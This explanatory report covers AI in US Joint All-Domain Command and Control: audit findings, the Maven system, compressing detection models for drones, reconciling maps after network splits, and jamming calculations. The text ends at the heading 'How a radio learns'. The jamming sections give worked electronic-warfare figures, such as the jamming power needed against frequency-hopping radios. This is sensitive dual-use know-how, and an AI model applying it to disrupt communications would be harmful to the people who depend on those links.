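# AI in Joint All-Domain Command and Control: Edge Processing, Decision Support and Automated Network Management under Jamming

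## What Joint All-Domain Command and Control is

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is a US military concept for connecting the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services through shared data and networks. Command and control (C2) is how a commander directs forces by gathering information, deciding, issuing orders and checking the results. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Department of Defense (DOD), which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War in 2025, outlined the goals in 2019. In 2023 it added another C, for "combined", to bring in allies, so newer documents write CJADC2. Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of DOD's AI office, wanted the extra letter to signal that "we operate and fight with our allies and partners all the time", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*.

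JADC2 is a concept spread over many programmes, not a single system. On its *CJADC2* page, DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes "a series of interconnected capabilities". Different offices buy, test and run these separately, so an official's announcement that JADC2 works is hard to assess without knowing which programme the official means and which systems it connected.

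Supporters of the concept propose using AI to process data near the front, to suggest courses of action (plans for which forces do what, when and by which route), and to keep the network running when an enemy jams or cuts the links.

### Separate networks and swivel chairs

Traditionally, each service built its own tactical network, and an Army network could not interface with a Navy or Air Force one, as Hoehn (2022) explained in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a background paper for Congress. The problem also existed within single services. DOD had to put a communications payload on U-2 spy planes to link the Air Force's F-22 and F-35 fighters. *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists this among several workarounds.

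The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed DOD's buying habits for poor connections between weapon systems in its April 2025 report, *Defense Command and Control*. DOD had concentrated on making each system perform its own mission well and treated connections to other systems as secondary. Contractors' proprietary designs made the systems even harder to connect.

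In DOD's large operations centres, data arrives from many systems on many displays, and analysts read it off one screen and type it into another system, which is usually called "swivel chair" analysis. Some of this copying would be needed even if the systems were well engineered, because two feeds may have different classification levels or formats, and someone has to repackage the data before it can be moved. A faster radio does not help with that, and neither does AI by itself. GAO reported that DOD acknowledges in its C2 modernisation strategy that its organisations cannot use AI effectively to sort the data coming into these centres.

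The main argument for changing this is speed. Under joint doctrine, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. According to Hoehn, officials have argued that future conflicts may leave commanders only hours, minutes or possibly seconds.

### Sense, make sense, act

DOD published its approach in March 2022, in the eight-page *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy*. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had signed the full strategy nearly a year earlier, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense (2022), which called the public version "a bit of a damp squib" because it gave so little idea of how the services would make JADC2 work. That criticism seems fair, but the summary does describe a cycle of three functions, which is useful for classifying each use of AI.

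To "sense" is to collect, combine and share data from all domains on friendly, enemy and neutral forces. To "make sense" is to analyse that data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy will do. To "act" is to decide and send the decision to the forces. DOD discusses AI mainly under "make sense", where it expects machines to collect and process large amounts of sensor data so that commanders need less time.

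In a hypothetical case, an Army radar near a port detects an object flying low and fast towards the docks. The nearest Army battery has run out of interceptors, but a Navy destroyer offshore has some. In a swivel-chair process, an Army operator passes the track (the radar's running estimate of the object's position and course) to an operations centre, where someone re-enters it by hand for the Navy. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second travels 15 kilometres for every minute this takes, so the coordinates are out of date when the ship receives them.

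Under JADC2 the same track would go through these steps:

1. Sense: the radar's software publishes the track in a shared format, with a time and a margin of error. Other sensors may hold tracks as well, and software has to judge whether they belong to one object or two. AI could do this matching, and could classify the object as a missile, an airliner or a drone.
2. Make sense: software projects the path, works out what is in danger, and compares the weapons that could reach the object in time. AI could rank the options.
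3. Act: a commander with authority over the destroyer approves or refuses. The order goes to the ship, and a report of the result comes back. AI could choose the frequencies and routes for these messages, as it could for the track in the first step.

The commander in the last step sees a short list of options and probably never looks at the raw radar returns. If the software wrongly merged two tracks at the start, the resulting recommendation can still look sensible. Hoehn raised the more general concern that commanders may not understand the information behind a recommendation or the process that produced it.

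The human decision may also come much earlier than in the port example. DOD expects AI tools to create a need for "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", permissions that commanders grant in advance and that take effect when a defined event occurs. In the port example, an admiral might have authorised the shot before the radar detected anything.

DOD officials like to compare the goal to Uber, whose software matches a rider with a driver by distance, travel time and other factors. JADC2 would match a target with a weapon. The analogy explains the matching well, but not the conditions it would have to work under. Uber runs on commercial cellular and Wi-Fi networks that nobody is trying to destroy, and its riders want to be found. The sceptics in Hoehn's paper doubted that DOD could field a network that reliably connects sensors to weapons amid heavy electronic warfare, or that it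 could afford one. They also asked who would hold authority across domains, since commanders traditionally receive authority within one domain at a time.

### When the links fail

The military calls the sceptics' scenario DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. A denied link carries no data. A degraded link works, but slowly or with errors. An intermittent link comes and goes, and a limited one has little capacity even when it is working normally. Software that copes with one of these conditions may fail under another. For example, a program that can handle a slow download may still fail if the connection drops every thirty seconds.

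DDIL matters most at the tactical edge, meaning the vehicles, aircraft, ships, command posts and handheld devices near the fighting, where power, computing and connections are scarce. Units there prepare a PACE plan, a ranked list of ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A battalion might use a satellite link first, then a local radio network, then high-frequency radio, which is slow but reaches beyond the horizon, and finally a soldier carrying a message. With a plain PACE plan, a person has to notice that a link has been lost and move everyone to the next one. With automated network management, software chooses frequencies, routes, priorities or connections without a person making each change.

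In its 2022 strategy, DOD called for "universal and continuous information sharing", but also for forces that can operate with minimal guidance when an enemy has disabled their communications completely. For the second goal it relies on mission command, an old practice in which subordinates learn what the senior commander wants to achieve and carry on by themselves when the link breaks. Mission command does not require AI, and trained people who know the plan are fairly robust, so an automated network has to outperform them.

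### The kinds of AI involved

GAO describes AI as largely the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Because this definition is so broad, three narrower terms are more useful.

Machine learning is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers can train a classifier on thousands of labelled radar returns to label new ones, but its labels are less reliable when the new returns look unlike the training set.

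Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and reward. A radio might try a channel, gain a point if the message arrives and lose one if it doesn't. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the choices that earn more points in the long run. The software learns whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what the designer intended.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise reports and draft plans, but can also state false things fluently.

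### The service programmes

Each military department has its own flagship effort. According to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another think tank, the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) began as a replacement for the E-3 AWACS radar plane and grew into a broad C2 initiative that will rely on hundreds of Space Force satellites to carry data. The Navy's Project Overmatch, which CSBA calls secretive, develops data networks and infrastructure for ships operating far apart. The Army uses Project Convergence to test ways of using data and communications to fight faster, and is developing a new battlefield network under its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) programme.

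NGC2 is still in testing, but its design gives a clear picture of the parts such a network needs. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers:

- The application layer holds the tools that soldiers use, including a common operating picture, which is a shared display of things like terrain and enemy positions.
- The data layer gives all the applications one common source to draw on, and shares tactical information with the help of AI and machine learning services.
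- The infrastructure layer supplies storage and computing, both with a cloud connection and without one.
- The transport layer moves data between users, over equipment such as high-frequency radios and jam-resistant satellite links.

The three uses of AI involve different layers. Suggested courses of action appear in the applications and depend on the data layer. Processing near the front needs infrastructure that works without a cloud. Automated network management acts on the transport layer. If it fails, the other layers may keep running on each machine but can no longer share new information.

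### Announced progress, and what the auditors found

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Defense Secretary, said that the "minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now" and called it fast and extremely reliable. She said she could not disclose its location or purpose for security reasons (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). The secrecy may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking her claims. Hicks credited the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), in which the CDAO tests software on live data about every three months.

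GAO's report, published just over a year later, is much less positive. DOD had no framework to guide investment in JADC2 or measure progress towards it. The services and the combatant commands (the 11 headquarters that run US operations) were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. GAO interviewed officials at all 11 commands, and those at several could not explain how their work fitted into JADC2. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard the original slogan, connecting "every sensor to every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 DOD produced a list of 12 functions that JADC2 systems should perform, one of which is to generate courses of action and select the best. GAO considered this a step forward but found that DOD still had no way to track progress against the list.

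Some of the obstacles were rules on sharing information with allies rather than technical problems. Officials described a secret database, critical to cooperation between the US, Britain and Australia, that was marked as off limits to all foreigners. Similarly, if Japan and Australia each have a data-sharing agreement with the US but not with each other, the US cannot put both into the same network. The team that coordinates JADC2 told GAO that fixing such problems was beyond its remit.

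The report also describes progress, though mostly as claimed by the organisations concerned. US Central Command said that data-sharing tools from a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000.

GAO recommended that DOD build a framework to guide investment and track progress, set up a way to share lessons from experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. DOD agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, replying that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would be enough. GAO accepted that this could largely work once the process matured, if it included clear guidance and accurate tracking. In late July 2026, GAO's page for the report still listed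 all three recommendations as open, with no confirmed action on any of them.

DOD is now pursuing CJADC2 mainly through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also asked for a plan that would consider putting one manager in charge of CJADC2 across DOD, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). A single accountable manager would partly provide what GAO wanted, although DefenseScoop did not report the memo as a response to GAO.

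DOD planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget programme that funds Maven, and requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, 2026). The number of Maven users has passed 100,000, according to a DOD official (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened access to all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). DOD also plans to embed AI agents in Maven through its Agent Network project (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026).

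However, user counts are weak evidence for JADC2, because thousands of people can look at the same map while an Army radar track still has no direct path to a Navy ship. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and wondered which one Maven would become. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that the outlet asked DOD in August 2026 how far CJADC2 integration had progressed across the commands, and the official who replied did not directly answer.

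Maven also runs in the cloud, which is a problem when links go down. The 2027 request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections at the tactical edge. DefenseScoop put the request for expanding access to Maven itself at more than $1.5 billion.

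## Running AI on equipment near the front

A model that runs on the drone or vehicle collecting the data does not need the cloud. Engineers call this edge inference, where "inference" means using a trained model on new data. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, gives the example of a drone that classifies objects in its camera feed and adjusts its flight path without waiting for a connection.

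People use "edge" loosely. In the essay *5G & Edge Computing*, Molinari (2023), an Air Force captain, called for servers near the front on a military 5G network, so that data would not have to go back to an operations centre first. The data would travel a shorter distance, but a drone would still lose its AI if jamming cut the link to the server. In *Tactical ISR/C2 Integration with AI/ML Augmentation*, Maule (2022) of the Naval Postgraduate School tested a rugged box of four servers with room for 122 terabytes of data. He gave up on one Microsoft product for edge sites because, at the time, it could not run without a connection to Microsoft's public cloud. At the other extreme, *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes software that tracks people from the air and runs on hardware that draws milliwatts.

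### From the sensor to the message

On a small drone looking for vehicles, the chain would run roughly like this:

1. The camera passes frames to a small onboard computer, which corrects them and cuts large images into tiles.
2. A detection model processes each tile. For every object it finds, it outputs a box around the object, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. Software drops the detections that score below a set threshold, merges duplicates, and converts the box into map coordinates from the drone's own position and camera angle. Any error in the drone's position carries over to the object's.
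4. The radio sends a short message with the class, coordinates, time and score.
5. If the link allows, a cropped picture follows, then perhaps a video clip. The full recording stays on board until the drone lands or someone asks for part of it.

Suppose the camera produces video at 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s) and the radio link carries 64 kilobits per second (kbit/s). The video needs 78 times the link's capacity. Two 200-byte detection messages a second need 2 × 200 × 8 = 3,200 bits per second, or 3.2 kbit/s, which is 5% of the link. In the remaining 60.8 kbit/s, a 50-kilobyte picture of one vehicle takes just under seven seconds to send, so a commander can look at it before deciding. A ten-second video clip takes nearly 14 minutes, which is too slow for the commander to follow the vehicle on video.

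These are best-case numbers. Addressing, encryption and repeated transmissions all take up capacity, and drones usually share a link. Twenty drones sending detections at this rate would fill the link, leaving no capacity for images.

### Making the model fit

A neural network, the usual kind of detection model, consists mostly of millions of learned numbers called parameters. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, which cuts the memory they need to a quarter and reduces the computing power needed for the arithmetic. It also makes the parameters less precise. If they lie between -1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, so 0.500 and 0.503 become the same number. In *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025), quantisation shrank a detector from 22.5 to 6.4 megabytes so that it could run on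 a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a credit card.

Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, measured how much accuracy a ship detector lost when quantised to 8 bits. The study concerns civilian satellites, but the problem is much the same, because they collect more imagery than their links can carry. The researchers trained the detector on satellite images of harbours and coasts, then tested the original and quantised versions on images containing about 1,600 vessels. Average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 86.1 to 81.4. The share of vessels found fell from 83.8% to 76.1%, and the number missed rose from 267 to 394.

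False alarms fell from 236 to 198. The quantised model had become more conservative, giving lower scores to three quarters of the vessels that both versions found, so more vessels fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 cut the share of missed vessels to 17%, about the same as for the full-precision model, but increased false alarms. An engineer who quantises a model without adjusting the threshold may therefore miss targets unnecessarily.

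A poor calibration method can reduce accuracy more than quantisation itself. Engineers run sample images through the model and record how large its internal signals get, then use this to choose the range that the 256 values should cover. A range that is too wide leaves some values unused, and one that is too narrow cuts off large signals. The 8-bit detector in *Moving Like a Human* scored 0.694 with a suitable method, compared with 0.702 at full precision, but it scored 0.361 with the software library's default method, with the same parameters and apparently no warning.

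Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, which can recover some of the accuracy that pruning loses. Sabaghian, Keyvanrad and Moghadami (2025), in *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8*, combined the two on a detector for drone images. They first trained the network to push the weight of unimportant channels (groups of internal signals) towards zero, then removed those channels and trained the remaining network to reproduce the original's internal signals. The model shrank from 25.85 million parameters to 6.85 million, and its speed rose from 26 frames per second to 45. Its accuracy score fell by 2.7%, to 47.9 out of 100. The full-size model had scored only about 50, so the small, crowded objects in drone images limited accuracy much more than the compression did.

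Designers can also save computation by letting a neural network stop partway through processing a frame. *BlankSkip* (2026) applies this to tiny drones, which raises the average number of frames they process with little loss of accuracy.

None of this saves much power if the computer draws a lot even when idle. The board that Goudemant and colleagues used drew about 30 watts while working and nearly 27 watts while idle, so the energy per image depended mostly on how long the board stayed on.

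### What local filtering costs

When a drone sends only its detections, people upstream can't see anything its detector missed. They also receive its false alarms, which can outnumber the real targets. Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 objects, of which 50 are targets, and its detector finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It reports 45 real targets and about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,950). Because targets are rare, fewer than one report in three is correct. If only five of the objects were targets, about 4% of the reports would be correct at the same rates.

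A person can check false alarms against a cropped picture. The five missed targets are harder to catch because they may leave nothing upstream to check. Reviewing a random sample of the roughly 9,855 unflagged objects doesn't help much, because a reviewer would have to look at nearly 2,000 objects for each missed target found, on average.

Requiring a radar to confirm what the camera flags reduces false alarms. If the radar has the same error rates as the camera and their mistakes are unrelated, false alarms drop from about 100 to about one. But the pair then finds only 81% of the targets, about 40 of the 50. The two sensors' mistakes are also often related, since a truck under a dense canopy may be hard for both to detect.

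Sending more than the bare detection is the other remedy. Goudemant and colleagues compared four options for their satellite, using the lower threshold to keep more vessels:

| What the satellite sends | Data volume | What happens to a vessel the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| A record of each detection | 9 bytes per detection | Lost |
| Cropped pictures of detections | 3% of the scene | Lost (17% of vessels) |
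| Every tile with at least one detection | 29% of the scene | Kept if the detector found another vessel in the tile (2% lost) |
| Crops, plus the rest of the scene heavily compressed | Depends on the compression | Kept at lower quality |

Sending tiles looked worthwhile in the study because the harbours were full of ships, and a missed ship usually had a detected neighbour. A lone missile launcher in a wood has no neighbour, so sending tiles would probably miss it about as often as sending crops.

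In the same study, the model assigned the wrong type to about one in seven detected vessels, both before and after quantisation. Such errors hardly matter when deciding which pictures to keep, but they are serious for a weapon, because the type may distinguish a target from an ambulance.

### The Atlantic Council's four layers

Not every step has to run on the sensor. An August 2023 memo from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, spreads the work over four layers: Cartwright and Kandasamy (2023), in *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence and the Edge Continuum for Joint All-Domain Dominance*. James Cartwright is a retired Marine general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jags Kandasamy is chief executive of Latent AI, which sells software for edge AI, so he has a commercial interest in the design. Unlike the four layers of NGC2, which are functions, these are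 mostly places:

- The tactical edge consists of drones, other sensors and soldiers' devices with little power or memory. Small models there recognise familiar signals and pass unfamiliar ones up.
- The operational edge gathers filtered data from many devices, mostly in one domain, and is the first place to combine sensors. It can forward the data or only its conclusions.
- The command edge draws on several operational sites and mainly informs people who make decisions. It also adds context to data and sends it on for training new models.
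- The strategic or enterprise edge consists of DOD's central data centres, which have wired connections. It holds the "model factory", where the services train, secure and distribute models.

Cartwright and Kandasamy assume that every layer except the strategic one works with constrained or denied links, and that an enemy may attack or deceive any of them. Their main principle is to do each job as near the sensor as possible and pass only the harder problems up. This is sensible, but it depends on the small model flagging the hard ones. A detector can give a wrong label with high confidence to a vehicle that was not in its training data, and then it passes nothing up. The memo describes a design but gives no measurements. It also allows the tactical layer to direct fire from machine to machine, without a person in between.

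### What the Army is building

In December 2025, the Army had "no algorithms in foxholes – yet," according to an article on its website, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). The 4th Infantry Division had trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, with the commander deciding whether to fire. But Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army's C2 office, warned that limits on storage and computing made the foxhole "an entirely different story" from headquarters.

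Little had changed by September 2026. "The things I deploy today in the cloud, I can't deploy at the edge," said Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, in an interview reported in ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*. The same article describes the Army programme that seems closest to the field, TITAN, a ground station that uses AI to process sensor data for targeting. It is much larger than anything a soldier carries. The Army has ordered the first eight production systems from Palantir and Anduril for $192 million, with delivery over 18 months.

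The Army is developing a "model armory" for smaller devices under Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which the U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) announced in March. Soldiers would describe what they need, and the armory would deliver a model that works without a connection. webAI (2026), a company working on the armory, says soldiers would describe their needs in a conversation with the software, which would package the model for their devices.

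David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, compared the armory of AI models to "an arms room where you go and draw out the weapon that you need" in Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (April 2026). His example was a model that recognises certain vehicles in a particular region under current weather conditions. The model then stays in the armory, where other units can adapt it. The article reported that ARIA's teams expected to deliver full capability within a year. It also quoted webAI's Jason Rathje, who said that the infrastructure for sharing models between devices without a cloud "doesn't really exist broadly today in the military or the commercial market".

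A unit has to draw its weapons from the arms room before it leaves, and the comparison holds for AI models because a unit that has lost its links can only use those already stored nearby. The comparison fits testing less well, because a rifle that fires on the range will fire in the field, but a detector tailored to fog in a new region needs test images of fog from that region, and the unit requesting it may have none. Neither the Army's announcement nor webAI's gives accuracy figures.

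Companies also sell language models for disconnected use. In *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, EdgeRunner AI announced a model built with the Army's AI centre to run locally. The company claims up to 37% fewer errors on six Army benchmarks, but the partners created those benchmarks as part of the same project. A Legion Intelligence product switches automatically from a large cloud model to a local one when the network drops, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion Intelligence Introduces Edge AI Offerings* (2026). Legion demonstrated it in two military exercises. The local model will usually be weaker, so staff need to know which model produced the summary they are reading.

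### When models go out of date

When a unit loses its links, its AI models no longer receive updates, and they can become less accurate as the battlefield changes. For example, snow can fall, or the enemy can paint its trucks or bring in a new type of vehicle. Engineers call this loss of accuracy "drift". A cut-off unit has difficulty detecting it because measuring accuracy requires labelled examples, and new images arrive without labels. Operators have to rely on indirect signs, such as falling confidence scores or more frequent manual corrections.

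The link's data rate limits which new models a unit can receive from the rear. At 64 kbit/s, the 6.4-megabyte detector described earlier takes about 13 minutes to send, and the 22.5-megabyte original takes about 47 minutes. A language model with 8 billion parameters is 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and would take nearly six days. Engineers can sometimes send only the changed parameters, but a unit would normally receive a model of that size on a disk or before it deploys.

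The alternative is to retrain models in the field. Programme head Joe Welch told Heininger that the Army wants model developers and soldiers to be able to "fine-tune models at the edge". Striveworks (2026), an NGC2 contractor, claims that operators can detect drift and retrain models "in minutes rather than months", even when disconnected. Its press release does not report the retrained models' accuracy. Roberts has said that the Army's workforce does not yet have the skills to train and fine-tune models, so it is unclear who would do this under fire.

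Retraining a model in the field can also introduce errors. A few dozen new pictures can teach a model to recognise a new truck but make it worse at recognising the old ones. If soldiers mislabel the pictures, the model learns the mistake. Units that retrain separately also end up with different models, which may give the same object different names. A careful unit would test the new model on stored images of both old and new objects and keep the previous version as a fallback. Central retraining, as in the Atlantic Council design, allows better testing and keeps everyone on the same version, but a unit that has lost its link can't receive the update until the link returns.

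### When copies of the picture diverge

Two devices a hundred metres apart with a working radio link may still be unable to exchange data if their software sends everything through a central server they can't reach. *Cloud is Down?*, from the Marine Corps newsletter Compass Points, quotes a warning about this dependency from a Defense One article. That article, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running when the cloud goes down* (Tucker, 2026), reports that the Marines are looking at ways to keep AI tools working without the cloud. One candidate is software from Ditto, a company that says it can build a network out of "whatever transports the customer brings".

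Direct links keep neighbouring devices in contact, but groups of devices can still lose contact with each other. Suppose two companies lose contact at 10:00 with identical maps, both showing an enemy truck on a road. At 10:04 Company A's drone finds the truck parked in an orchard, and a soldier moves its symbol on the map. At 10:09 Company B hits a different truck on the road, mistakes it for the one on the map, and marks that one as destroyed. Each map is plausible on its own, but they now disagree about where the truck is and whether it was destroyed.

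No software can fully prevent this. Under the CAP theorem, a proven result in computer science, a system on a split network cannot both answer every request and guarantee that each answer reflects the latest change. It has to wait for agreement or act on data that may be old, and the right choice depends on the decision. If a shore battery and a destroyer are both tracking an incoming missile and cannot talk to each other, waiting may mean that nobody fires. Acting separately may waste an interceptor, but that is probably better than losing the port. For artillery fire near friendly troops, it is safer to wait until someone confirms where they are, because vehicles moving at 40 km/h can be almost 7 km from their last reported position after ten minutes.

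Planners can avoid some of these choices by dividing the work before the links fail, for example by assigning each battery its own sector. Software can at least show when each symbol on the map was last updated.

Each device logs every change it makes while cut off so that the devices can reconcile their data later. Each log entry includes an identifier, the device that made the change, and a sequence number. When the link returns, the devices compare which numbers they already have from each other, then send only the missing changes. In Maule's design, nodes work offline and synchronise with a central site when communications allow, using software that can record a stream of events and replay it later.

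Ten drones, each producing 3.2 kbit/s of detections, build up a backlog of about 14 megabytes during an hour without a link. When a 64 kbit/s link comes back, their live messages take half its capacity, and the backlog takes another hour to clear through the other half. If the software sent everything oldest first, the commander's map would be out of date for that whole hour. It makes more sense to send the current positions first and the history afterwards.

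Most changes merge easily. If one company has added a minefield and the other has moved its own vehicles, the merged map includes both changes. The software needs a rule for conflicting changes. The simplest rule keeps the latest entry, which in the example would delete a live truck from the map because Company B's mistake came five minutes after Company A's correct report. This rule also relies on accurate clocks, and a device that sets its clock by GPS may drift when an enemy jams the signal. Another rule gives priority to whoever is responsible for the object, which works well for a unit's own position but badly for enemy vehicles, since no unit is responsible for them. The cautious option is to keep both entries and ask a person to choose, though there could be hundreds of conflicts after a long break in communications.

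Programmers can use conflict-free replicated data types, which are data structures that guarantee all copies will be identical once they have received the same changes, in any order. The copies can still all be wrong in the same way, such as by showing the same incorrect location for a truck.

Merging reports can also make the picture look more certain than it is. Combining a vehicle's position from two independent sensors, each with a typical error of 100 metres, reduces the error to about 71 metres. If two units have passed on the same radar report, combining their copies leaves the error at 100 metres, but software that has no record of where the reports came from will still display 71. Each report therefore has to carry a label of its original source through every merge.

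## Jamming, and radios that learn to avoid it

An enemy can jam a unit's radios to cut it off from its network. A jammer transmits on the receiver's frequency with enough power that the receiver cannot pick out the intended signal. The textbook *EW 102* explains that the target is always the receiver. Jamming therefore has to reach the ground station to block a drone's video, and the drone itself to block the pilot's commands. A drone near a jammer may keep sending video after it stops receiving those commands.

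### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Whether the jammer succeeds depends mostly on the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver, written J/S. In free space, with no ground or obstacles in the way, received power falls with the square of the distance. Dividing the jammer's received power by the transmitter's gives:

J/S = (PjGj / PtGt) × (dt / dj)²

- Pj and Pt are the power of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter, in watts.
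- Gj and Gt are their antenna gains, meaning how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver.
- dj and dt are the distances from the jammer and from the transmitter to the receiver.

The frequency and the receiver's own antenna drop out of the formula as long as they affect both signals equally.

Suppose a 5-watt radio transmits from 5 km away and a 500-watt jammer transmits from 25 km away, with equal antenna gains. The jammer has 100 times the power, but it is five times as far away, which reduces its relative strength by a factor of 25. J/S is (500 / 5) × (5 / 25)² = 4, which engineers usually express in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm) as 6 dB. The jamming arrives four times as strong as the signal, and most ordinary links would fail.

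If the radio could be on any of 100 channels, the jammer has to spread its 500 watts across all of them. Each channel gets 5 watts, and J/S falls to 0.04, or -14 dB, so the signal is 25 times stronger than the jamming. The power on the other 99 channels has no effect because, as the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack* notes in the case of radar, only jamming power inside the receiver's passband (the frequencies it lets through) counts. To restore a J/S of 4 on every channel, the jammer would need 50 kilowatts.

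Distance deserves as much attention as power, according to JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), an article in an electronic-warfare trade journal. A transmitter and receiver can "burn through" jamming by moving close enough together. In the article's example, the jamming and the transmitter's signal arrive equally strong when the transmitter is 2.5 km from the receiver.

How much jamming a link can tolerate depends on its waveform, the way the radio encodes data into a signal. A fast video link may need a signal ten times stronger than the jamming, while a slow link that spreads each bit over a long transmission can work with a signal weaker than the jamming. Terrain also matters, because received power between antennas close to the ground can fall with roughly the fourth power of distance. That would cut J/S in the example from 4 to 0.16. A jammer on an aircraft avoids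 most of that loss.

### Types of jammer

*Jamming Concepts*, a text from an Army course, describes three basic types. A spot jammer puts all its power on one frequency. A barrage jammer covers many frequencies at once, which takes a lot of power and blocks friendly radios. A sweep jammer moves a narrow signal across the band, so each channel gets full power, but only briefly. A fourth type, the reactive jammer, listens for a transmission and then jams the channel it is on.

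*Ultra-CAN* (2026), a paper on drone communications, gives the share of a hopping radio's transmissions that different jammers hit when there are eight channels. The last column of the table assumes that all jammers have the same total power.

| Jammer | Transmissions hit | Power on a jammed channel |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage | 100% | One eighth |
| Partial-band, covering two channels | 25% | Half |
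| Sweep | 12.5% | Full |
| Reactive | Depends on its reaction time | Full |

For the barrage, partial-band and sweep jammers, the share of transmissions hit multiplied by the fraction of full power used is always one eighth. They spread their power differently, but none of them detects which frequency the radio is using. A reactive jammer does detect it, so it can hit most transmissions at full power.

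The drawback of reactive jamming is delay. If a radio sends 16 short bursts on each channel before it moves, a jammer that needs four bursts to react can hit the other 12. If the radio moves after four bursts, it leaves just as the jamming starts. Distance adds a delay that no engineer can remove. Suppose the jammer is 25 km from both ends of a 5 km link. The signal takes 83 microseconds to reach the jammer and the jamming takes another 83 to reach the receiver, while the direct signal takes only 17. A radio that leaves each channel within 150 microseconds would escape even a jammer that reacts instantly. One that hops 100 times a second stays on each channel for 10,000 microseconds, which gives the jammer plenty of time to react.

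### The established defences

The best-known defence is frequency hopping, which the Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) lists under "electronic protection", the military's name for shielding its own equipment from electronic attack. The transmitter and receiver use a shared secret key and synchronised clocks to compute the same random-looking sequence of channels, and they move through it together. An enemy without the key has to spread its power thinly across the channels, accept hitting only a fraction of the hops, or react to each hop very fast. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits to each message so that the receiver can rebuild the data when it loses only some of the hops.

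Directional antennas change the gains in the formula. A transmitting antenna with ten times the gain towards the receiver cuts J/S in the example from 4 to 0.4. A receiving antenna that is ten times more sensitive towards the transmitter than towards the jammer cuts it another tenfold, to 0.04, the same as making the jammer cover 100 channels. JED attributes most improvement in communications, and in jamming, to better antennas. A 1990 U.S. Army manual calls a properly positioned one-directional antenna the least vulnerable to jamming. But someone has to keep the antenna pointed, which is difficult on a moving vehicle, and the antenna does not help if the jammer is directly behind the friendly transmitter.

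Transmitting at lower power makes a signal harder to find, which can help against a reactive jammer. But it makes barrage jamming more effective, because halving the transmitter's power doubles the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S). The Lightning Press' *Electronic Warfare (EW) Operations*, a commercial summary of doctrine, recommends lower power together with short transmissions and directional antennas. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* advises units to use the frequencies that the enemy is least able to find, intercept or jam.

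A relay shortens the distance the signal has to travel. With one halfway along the 5 km link, J/S falls from 4 to about 1 on each leg, and it falls further if a hill hides the relay from the jammer. But the relay is another piece of equipment to power and protect, and the radios have to send everything twice.

Combining these defences gives the hopping radio with a relay a J/S of 0.01 against a barrage over 100 channels. None of these defences requires machine learning, so a radio that learns should be compared with a well-defended conventional radio rather than an undefended one.

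### How a radio learns

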